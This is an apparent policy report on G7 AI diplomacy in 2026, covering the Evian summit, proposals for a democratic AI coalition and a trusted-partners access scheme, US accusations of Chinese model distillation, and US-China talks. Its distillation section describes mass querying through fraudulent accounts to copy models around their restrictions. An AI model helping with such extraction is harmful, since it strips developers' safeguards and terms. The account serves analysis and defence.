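The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, two weeks before the order against Anthropic, to prepare for the leaders' summit at Evian. The ministers, including the American representative, agreed that criminals or hostile states might use AI to develop weapons. The leaders wrote less about such dangers than their ministers had. The ideas that got the most attention at Evian, including a plan to give allies access to restricted American models, do not appear in any text the leaders adopted.

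### What the digital ministers agreed

In their declaration (G7, 2026), the ministers recognised that AI "may be misused by malicious actors", for example to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They added that design flaws or weak security can also make AI systems risky. The leaders had discussed none of these risks in their Kananaskis statement on AI a year earlier. The ministers' list is still shorter than the one in the 2023 Hiroshima code, which also covered nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves.

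The ministers promised to deal with these risks in a "pro-innovation" way and to make sure governments understood advanced AI. Their main new activity on risk was talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The talks were to begin before the end of France's presidency, and members of the renamed network of testing institutes and the OECD would take part.

Common testing methods would help governments compare the risks of different models. If two developers each rate their model's biological risk as moderate after running quite different tests, a government reading both assessments cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Common methods would also make it easier for one country to rely on another's results. But the ministers did not promise to accept each other's results, and they listed "promoting innovation and driving adoption" among the purposes of the talks.

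Most of the declaration concerns other subjects, including a shared vocabulary for how "open" an AI model is, a tool for small firms to check whether they are ready for AI, and the protection of children online. France had the most trouble with the environment. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) calls AI's energy impact a key sticking point with the United States and reports that the final text deals only with energy consumption. In fact, the text also covers natural resources, but not emissions or the climate. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect robust action from Washington, and counted it as progress that the Americans had agreed to discuss the issue. The published passage on energy still has two stray closing brackets, which may be left over from the negotiations, since negotiators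 use square brackets to mark disputed wording.

### The leaders' paragraph on frontier AI

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, and devoted none of them to AI as such. They dealt with frontier models in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), dated 17 June. It has about 100 words on AI before it turns to quantum technology, whereas the Kananaskis statement on AI had about 1,800. The leaders gave out three tasks:

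- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should do this together with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7 cyber expert group, which advises the finance ministers and central banks, should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
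- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

The emphasis on finance makes sense given governments' alarm that spring over Anthropic's Mythos, which security experts feared could make attacks on banks much more effective. No European bank had access to the model, according to the Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). To judge whether banks could withstand attacks using such a model, supervisors need to talk to its developer and to the banks that have tried it.

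The leaders set no deadline for these tasks and asked nobody to report back. News reports made the tasks sound firmer than they were. Stargardter's Reuters article *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* said that finance officials and regulators had to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, but the leaders had only asked them to discuss it.

The paragraph does not mention testing models before release, sharing test results with allies, the Hiroshima code or the testing institutes. It omits chemical and biological weapons, which the digital ministers had named 19 days earlier. It also omits access to American models, which delegations were discussing in the same week.

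Two other lines in the growth statement look relevant to the Anthropic dispute. The call "on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" comes in a passage about energy and other commodities, so the leaders probably did not have AI in mind, though Europeans annoyed with Washington could read it as criticism. The leaders also promised to keep looking for weak points in critical technologies, to reduce "excessive dependencies" and prevent technology from leaking. Allies could apply the aim of reducing dependencies to American AI. Washington could sign without accepting that reading because the promise appears in a paragraph on "non-market policies", the G7's usual term for Chinese subsidies and similar practices.

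The Chatham House commentary *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) concludes that the leaders failed to address two urgent matters: public guardrails on AI development, and many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory. It attributes this failure to French planning, saying that Macron built the agenda around what Trump would tolerate and left out climate change, the future of the trading system and broad rules for digital technology. Macron also moved the summit's dates to avoid Trump's birthday celebrations.

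As Chatham House points out, the other six members and the guest countries could have issued extra declarations without asking the United States to sign. Macron decided against this to avoid risking a quarrel. His choice had some benefits, since Trump stayed to the end this time and signed a strong statement on Ukraine, but it also led to a text on frontier AI that calls for almost no action.

### A sentence about children

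Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks that the leaders agreed to much more. Bitter argues that the substance of Evian's digital commitments made up for their small number, and as evidence quotes the leaders as agreeing unanimously to share data and to have "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. If the leaders had agreed to this for frontier models, it would have been the most important AI commitment of the summit.

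The words Bitter quotes come from a different document, the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. In it, the G7 leaders wrote that research benefits from shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter's quotation ends just before that phrase. Even for children, the sentence only describes what is useful to researchers, and the leaders then promise to "support this research and evaluations".

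The call on minors is the more demanding of the two texts. The leaders wanted chatbot providers to build in default safety settings for young users "in a timely manner". They described the ban on sexual abuse material and similar content as non-negotiable in the development of AI. They also asked ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of the year, while the paragraph on frontier models has no such deadline. The Trump administration could evidently accept a G7 timetable on AI safety for children. All five guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) supported the call, but only three supported the growth statement, according to the G7 Research Group.

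### Lunch with the company heads

The leaders discussed frontier models more fully with the heads of a dozen technology companies at a working lunch on 17 June, the summit's last day. Kirton counts it as the second time G7 leaders had met private executives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet companies at Deauville in 2011. The lunch lasted about 110 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump brought three cabinet members, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic five days earlier.

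Five of the companies were American or American-owned:

- OpenAI (Sam Altman)
- Anthropic (Dario Amodei)
- Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis)
- Meta (Alexandr Wang)
- Salesforce (Marc Benioff)

France also invited a company from each G7 country other than the United States: Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. It invited Sarvam AI from India as well. Several of these companies specialize in areas such as images or video and do not compete with the largest American developers. Bitter reads the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members saw dependence on the United States as a liability.

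Reporters were not at the lunch, so published accounts rely on official summaries, company briefings and mostly anonymous participants. Many of these people had an interest in making the lunch sound productive. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, across from Amodei. According to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), he talked about an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT and digressed to the ceasefire with Iran. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, brought up the Hiroshima process, which the leaders had left out of their texts.

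Nobody seems to have confronted Trump about the shutdown. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told Politico that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and came up only in terms of interdependent supply chains. The European Commission had decided not to make an issue of it.

### Several proposals for working together

The participants put forward several ideas, which later accounts often run together.

| Idea | Main supporters | What it would do | American role |
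|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Amodei, Hassabis | Shape international rules and standards for AI | Leader |
| International forum | Altman | Agree on tests, analyse risks and give governments a place to cooperate | Leader, according to OpenAI |
| Platform for cooperation | Macron | Set common standards and share information on security | Not specified |
| Trusted partners scheme | European governments | Give selected countries or companies access to restricted American models | Owner of the rules on access |

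The coalition was the most ambitious proposal. Amodei wanted it to cover "structured access" to frontier models, meaning access under agreed conditions, and trade, excluding China, in chips and key components. He also wanted governments to work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes these details to anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. Two of the sources said Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney had responded to the shutdown a few days earlier by calling for Canada to diversify, so he apparently thought Canada could accept American leadership while preparing for it to fail.

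Amodei was asking for leadership from the government that had just forced Anthropic's two newest models offline. He told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) interprets this as a plea against AI rules that differ between countries, which would be expensive for a company that sells everywhere. Axios' *New global order* (2026), which confirmed the remark, interprets it as a call for democracies to stay together against authoritarian governments. Axios' interpretation fits better with the rest of what Amodei reportedly said, though a company in Anthropic's position would benefit either way.

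Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Altman's forum would establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Altman told the leaders not to leave these responsibilities to "AI labs like mine".

Governments already had bodies that did some of what Altman described. The network of testing institutes was publishing advice on methods, and the *International AI Safety Report* reviewed the evidence on risks. Neither came with a right to examine a company's models, and Altman does not appear to have offered one. A new forum could still have been worthwhile if it had brought this work to the attention of heads of government, who had not focused on it since Seoul.

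Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave reporters more details of the idea afterwards. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), he said that the United States would lead the forum, which would be for democratic countries, and that creating standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. This turns a safety discussion into a possible bargain in which allies adopt standards drawn up under American leadership and get some assurance of access in return.

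At the closing press conference, Macron said that governments had to regulate frontier models better, to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He wanted a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards and exchange information about security (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He presented the platform as the successor to the Global Partnership on AI. Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September.

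"This is exactly what we have agreed upon," Macron said, but none of the nine statements mentions the platform. His announcement was the host's account of a private conversation. Like a chair's statement, it is good evidence of what France wanted but not of what the United States had accepted. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful with it", but he did not publicly endorse the platform. The coalition's supporters also wanted Washington in charge, whereas Macron spoke of countries setting the standards jointly.

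Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, gave perhaps the most accurate summary when he told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something" (*French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, carried by WOKV, 2026).

### The trusted partners scheme

The proposed trusted partners scheme was a direct response to the order against Anthropic. It would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on foreign users, giving them access to American frontier models. Three diplomatic sources described it to Reuters on 16 June, after the Financial Times broke the story. One said several delegates had raised the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the summit's opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, and the third said no statement on the scheme was expected.

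If Washington trusted a whole country, that country's government could decide which hospitals, banks or ministries most needed the model. If Washington instead approved companies one at a time, it would make those decisions itself, and a small water utility might never get access. Approving companies would be easier to police, though, and was closer to how Anthropic had already been sharing Mythos. The sources did not say who would set the criteria or whether a partner could appeal if it lost its status.

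Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that both Europe and America would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped for close coordination with Washington but added that Europe had to catch up. Diplomats described the talks as "delicate and evolving", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

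Macron was blunter, calling the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment, so sharing it was in America's interest. He said that France would put more money into its AI industry in case cooperation broke down. He wanted security agencies to start working together first and expected progress on access within weeks.

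Washington could respond to this argument by granting limited exceptions. Al Majalla argues that the scheme would give some American allies broad access and others limited access or none, and would give the United States new leverage over all of them. Governments that had complained about depending on American decisions would still depend on them while asking for more favourable ones.

The scheme shared its name with the "trusted partners" in Trump's executive order of 2 June, who would receive new models early. Bitter later described the scheme as a way of building a US-led coalition on AI. A coalition would give allies some part in writing the rules, while a trusted partner would only need permission to use a model. Lehane's remark about standards as a pathway to access is the closest link between the two ideas.

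### Who would write the standards

Most participants liked the idea of common standards. Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, thought they would probably have the greatest effect and be "the most realistic to agree on". Mensch objected on commercial grounds. He told Politico that a company becomes unassailable in foreign markets by "owning the standards and enforcing them". In his view, American companies were asking others to trust them to set standards at home and then export them.

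Mensch had reason to be suspicious because his company competes with the Americans, but his concern is a familiar one. A standard might require expensive tests that a large developer already runs, or measure risks in a way that suits one company's products. Al Majalla similarly says that large companies can bear the cost of audits and compliance more easily than small firms. In Paris, Vance gave much the same warning about established companies that ask for regulation.

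The objection is stronger for some standards than for others. A shared test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would not obviously favour an American company, if outsiders could check how the test worked. Rules on which developers count as safe enough to sell to a hospital would be much easier to abuse. Good tests of frontier models would also be hard to write without the companies that build them, and most of those in the West are American. Europeans could reasonably accept American expertise but refuse to let American companies decide who passes.

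On 1 July, Brookings proposed a compromise in which the G7 would accept the executives' offer, but governments and civil society would join the process, governments would oversee it, and the resulting standards would be enforceable. It also wanted the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they let other developers connect to their systems and obtain computing power, with audits to check compliance. Google and Meta both fund Brookings, though neither would probably welcome these conditions.

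Brookings offers the Financial Action Task Force as its main precedent. The G7 created the task force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore these standards can be blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. The other example is the Basel Committee, which writes bank rules that national regulators enforce. Central bankers from the Group of Ten countries founded the committee in 1974, and it wrote the Basel III rules in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after that crisis.

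These cases show that an informal group can produce standards with real force, but also that much depends on national governments. The EU can enforce standards on companies that sell in Europe, and its AI law already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and inform regulators. Enforcing tests before release in the United States would depend on the federal government, and Trump's executive order of 2 June had just ruled out mandatory licensing. The market rules that Brookings wants would also do little about the danger Macron had described, of a powerful model getting into the wrong hands.

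### Did the dispute revive cooperation?

Politico gave the most hopeful account of the lunch. It reported that the dispute over Anthropic, "rather than dividing nations", could give new energy to international efforts to keep AI in check, which had been "floundering" since Trump's return to office. The article drew on interviews with and summaries from five attendees, who described a friendly discussion in which China came up several times as the common rival.

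Five days after Washington had cut them off, the allies used the lunch to ask for closer cooperation rather than complain, and the American officials stayed to discuss it. Kirton had predicted something similar the day before. He argued that all the leaders, including Trump, now shared interests in cybersecurity, staying ahead of China and protecting children, and that American companies did not want to deal with eight different sets of rules.

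Mythos better explains the new interest in frontier models than the order does. Anthropic had announced it in April, and Kirton names it as the first of two shocks that made leaders reconsider, with the order as the second. The timing also makes it hard to give the order most of the credit. The ministers wrote about misuse and planned their talks on risk assessment two weeks before it. French officials had also already arranged the session with the executives. Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* listed most of the guests on 12 June, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late that evening, French time.

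The order led directly to the trusted partners scheme, but much of the scheme's purpose was to repair damage the order had caused. Europeans and Canadians could use Fable until the evening of 12 June, and an exemption would have restored access for some of them. Access to Mythos would have been a real gain for European banks and governments. But giving allies access is different from keeping AI in check, which at Bletchley had meant testing models before release and sharing the results.

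Mensch's account suggests that the participants avoided the subject most likely to spoil the lunch, which would also help explain the good mood. Two days after the summit, Chatham House reached a much gloomier conclusion than Politico, mainly because it judged the leaders by what they had signed. Even so, it thought the other members would have welcomed the executives' apparent support for closer cooperation and fair access. The executives could promise to support this, but Anthropic had just learned that it could not keep a model available to allies without the American government's consent.

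## Rivalry with China as a reason to cooperate

People who attended the lunch at Evian told Politico that China was their common rival. If that rivalry can bring the G7 together on AI, the allies should be willing to back Washington in a dispute with Beijing. The United States had already accused Chinese companies of copying American models through a technique called distillation, and it wanted other governments to help.

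### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of carefully chosen questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This does not require breaking into a server or stealing the model's weights. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* explains that the result approximates the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", but it is an open question whether a model's answers count as trade secrets under American law.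 Distillation also raises a safety concern, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

### From company complaints to a government advisory

The companies complained first. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Eleven days later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

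The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Agencies were to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. The memorandum imposed no sanctions, but the day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports.

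The next day, the State Department sent a cable to American missions around the world, telling diplomats to raise the complaint with their foreign counterparts. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the cable's purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". The allies therefore knew about Washington's concerns seven weeks before the Evian summit.

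On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said had achieved world-class results on several benchmarks. Kratsios responded on 22 July, saying the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop the model. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between methods of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also said it had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips, according to Baptista, another Reuters reporter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

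America's National Security Agency, FBI and cybersecurity agency, CISA, made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. Moonshot alone, according to them, had distilled 18 American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies thought China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

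The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, since Anthropic could see the accounts and count the requests. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development is much harder to establish, because a count of requests does not show how much of a model's ability came from copied answers and how much from its developer's own research.

### China's denial and countercharge

China's commerce ministry replied in late July that the American accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It called them "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by Georgetown University's CSET. It also threatened to retaliate if Washington imposed sanctions, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

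The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be copies. This argument has some force for Fable. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is very little time to build a frontier model. But it may be enough time to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stages of training, and the September advisory did not rest on Fable alone.

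The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and at least one clearly has. According to Asia Times, Thinking Machines Lab said in July that it had trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Inkling's design largely followed a DeepSeek model. This differs somewhat from what American companies complain about, because Moonshot publishes its models for others to download and build on, whereas the Chinese companies are accused of getting around explicit restrictions. Still, the example makes it harder to present distillation as something only Chinese companies do. CSET noted that the ministry's position was awkward, since it rejected the charge while arguing that the practice was common in both countries.

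### No public support from the rest of the G7

No other G7 government is known to have joined the accusation, signed the September advisory or imposed a sanction over distillation. The three agencies that wrote the advisory were all American, though they had called for a coordinated response that would include "allied nations". Washington can usually find co-signers for this kind of document. For example, agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and Japan all signed an American advisory on Chinese state hackers in August 2025.

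The allies may have been helping quietly, since the advisory mainly asked for information to be shared, which governments seldom announce. Their help would be useful because a distiller can route requests through accounts and servers in any country, and an American agency cannot inspect them all. Rivalry with China therefore gives the allies a practical reason to cooperate. But this was also an easy opportunity to show a common front, if they had wanted to.

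They had several possible reasons to stay out of it. The alleged victims were American companies, and most of the evidence belonged to those companies or to American intelligence. Some businesses in allied countries also use Chinese models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, who predicted after the Anthropic order that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". A government that had just lost access to Fable for 19 days might reasonably hesitate to campaign against Chinese alternatives.

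Washington was hesitant as well to act against the Chinese companies it was accusing, and its allies could hardly be more severe than it was. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The grounds for that listing were military, but by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted anyone over distillation either, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how the administration was also defending open-weight models in general, which many American start-ups rely on.

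The measures that did hurt Chinese developers came from Washington and American companies. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that by late November, new American rules on access to overseas data centres and stronger defences at OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major models, expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. If these accounts are right, the United States could slow its rival considerably without the G7's help.

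### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The allies were more willing to work with Washington on supply chains. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance, at its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Eight other countries also joined, bringing the total to 24. According to Brookings, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

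This is probably the best evidence that competition with China can hold the allies together even after a quarrel. But Pax Silica is about who supplies the technology and has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July said that many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Several also questioned what the alliance had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap.

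China was building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. On 17 June 2026, while the G7 leaders ate lunch with the company heads at Evian, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up the work and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this open invitation with the trusted partners scheme.

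Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Venezuela, but no Western country. Brazil, a guest at Evian a month earlier, also signed. The agreement bases the organisation in Shanghai and tasks it with ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

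President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer for the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That criticism fits the Evian lunch rather well, but the new organisation's 29 founding members are also a small minority of UN member states.

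So far the organisation has offered little besides membership. A thousand training places a year is modest for so many countries, and participants in the Brookings discussion said the launch was more about "optics" than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download. A ministry that needs a cheap model now can use one of these without joining the organisation. This gives China an advantage over the G7, whose leaders made only vague promises to developing countries at Kananaskis.

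### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Ten days before the Shanghai signing, the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states, including China and every G7 country, could take part. The General Assembly had created the dialogue to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that G7 leaders promised at Kananaskis to respect.

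The governments discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight, but did not negotiate any rules. They also had the first report from a 40-member scientific panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. It made no recommendations, because its chairs thought that making them would politicise its evidence.

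China's appeal to developing countries suited this setting. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. That same week, also in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy used a UN agency's AI conference to launch an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The G7's digital ministers had planned six weeks earlier to hold their own talks on comparing risk assessments, so two groups of countries were now working separately on similar problems.

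The G7 members did not bring a common position to Geneva. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The delegation was low-level, but Washington did attend a forum that Kratsios had criticised in New Delhi for spreading fear. The EU, to which France, Germany and Italy belong, was more supportive. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, said governments needed a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. Brookings does not record separate positions for Britain, Canada or Japan.

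The UN process may be short. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue has only one more session planned, in New York in May 2027.

### Washington and Europe talk to Beijing

The Evian growth statement does not name China, and its criticism of "non-market policies" concerns trade. Macron had spoken with Xi before the summit, which is normal for a host and is weak evidence about AI diplomacy. But France had never tried to exclude China from international discussions of AI. China signed the declaration of Macron's 2025 Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

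Trump's contacts with Xi were more extensive. The two presidents met three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent each time.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, three weeks after the White House memorandum on distillation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run by Stanford University's DigiChina, was less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

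Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, two weeks after the advisory that accused six Chinese companies. The presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's announcement refers only to an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. Without a clear threshold for reporting, either government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident and say it had kept its promise.

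In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China, as a next step, to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to a report of the speech, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release had been the central idea of the allies' plan at Bletchley, but the leaders at Evian had left it out of their text. The Trump administration was now ready to discuss it with China, even though rivalry with China was supposed to unite the G7.

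The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump told the other leaders he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place.

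Washington can hold these talks without trusting Beijing. In 1971 the United States signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents, while leading an alliance against it. But an American president who negotiates directly with China has less need for the G7 as a go-between, and he may avoid joining allies in statements that would upset the talks. The decision on DeepSeek suggests that the president was already making that kind of trade-off.

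### Rules with or without China

The case for including China starts from the fact that a rule all the democracies accepted would still not cover the second-largest developer of AI. The UN panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including the other six members of the G7.

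The gap matters most for open-weight models. If the G7 required developers to test every model for its ability to write cyberattacks and to hold back any that failed, a criminal in Lyon could still download a Chinese model with the same ability, and nobody could recall it. Anthropic's tests after the June order support this concern, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China worked together on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Several also feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would together push countries into two blocs.

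Macron and the executives who called for a coalition at Evian wanted the democracies to agree first, and the need for secrecy is a good argument for doing so. A serious test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that governments would not want to give a rival, as does a report on how attackers got past a model's safeguards. The distillation dispute strengthens the argument, because American companies would be describing their defences to the Chinese government while accusing Chinese companies of breaking through them.

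A small group can also write a standard that others adopt later. Brookings proposed the Financial Action Task Force as a model for AI. The G7 created the task force in 1989, and China joined in 2007, when its rules were well established and a large economy had good reasons to join. But 18 years is a long time in AI, and China already has its own organisation to promote.

The two approaches are compatible if governments divide the work by subject. An alert about a runaway system or a dangerous open-weight model is of little use unless it reaches Beijing, and governments can send one without sharing a view of democracy. Detailed test results and access to restricted models can stay among allies. But the sequence that Macron and the executives favoured depends on the democracies agreeing. By November Washington had promised Beijing a channel for AI incidents, while Trump was still rejecting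 international rules of any kind.

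## What followed Evian: ministers' talks and the Paris call

Macron left Evian expecting progress within weeks on access to American models, and he wanted ministers to finish in September the plans for his platform of democracies. Neither happened as he had described. The Trump administration created a programme for "trusted partners", but it was for companies, and no allied government appears to have joined it. In November Macron obtained shared commitments on frontier AI from several governments and developers, but outside the G7 and without the United States.

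### The trusted partners scheme after June

The scheme that diplomats had described to Rose and colleagues would have let selected countries or companies use American models that Washington had closed to foreigners. It became less urgent on 1 July, when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. But Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, and the allies had no assurance of access to the next model.

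The early signs were discouraging. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Axios concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

Anthropic had picked the first users of Mythos itself, but by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). The idea of the government selecting users was already in Trump's executive order of 2 June. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the order's trusted partners as "government-selected".

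In early August, officials finished the framework for carrying out the order and showed it to invited companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, during the 30 days in which the government can examine a model before release, the framework limits employees' access to the model, requires a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of who has used it. The order also requires nondisclosure rules and protection against insiders, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These precautions are sensible for a model that might write cyberattacks, but they could make it harder for a developer to bring in a foreign tester, as Anthropic had done with Britain's AI Security Institute before launching Fable.

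Because the White House kept the text of the AI framework private, allies were "left guessing", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

American companies were keen to join the programme but seem to have been confused about it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", because members get the most advanced models before the public does. Even a few weeks' head start is valuable to a bank that wants to fix its software before attackers have a similar model.

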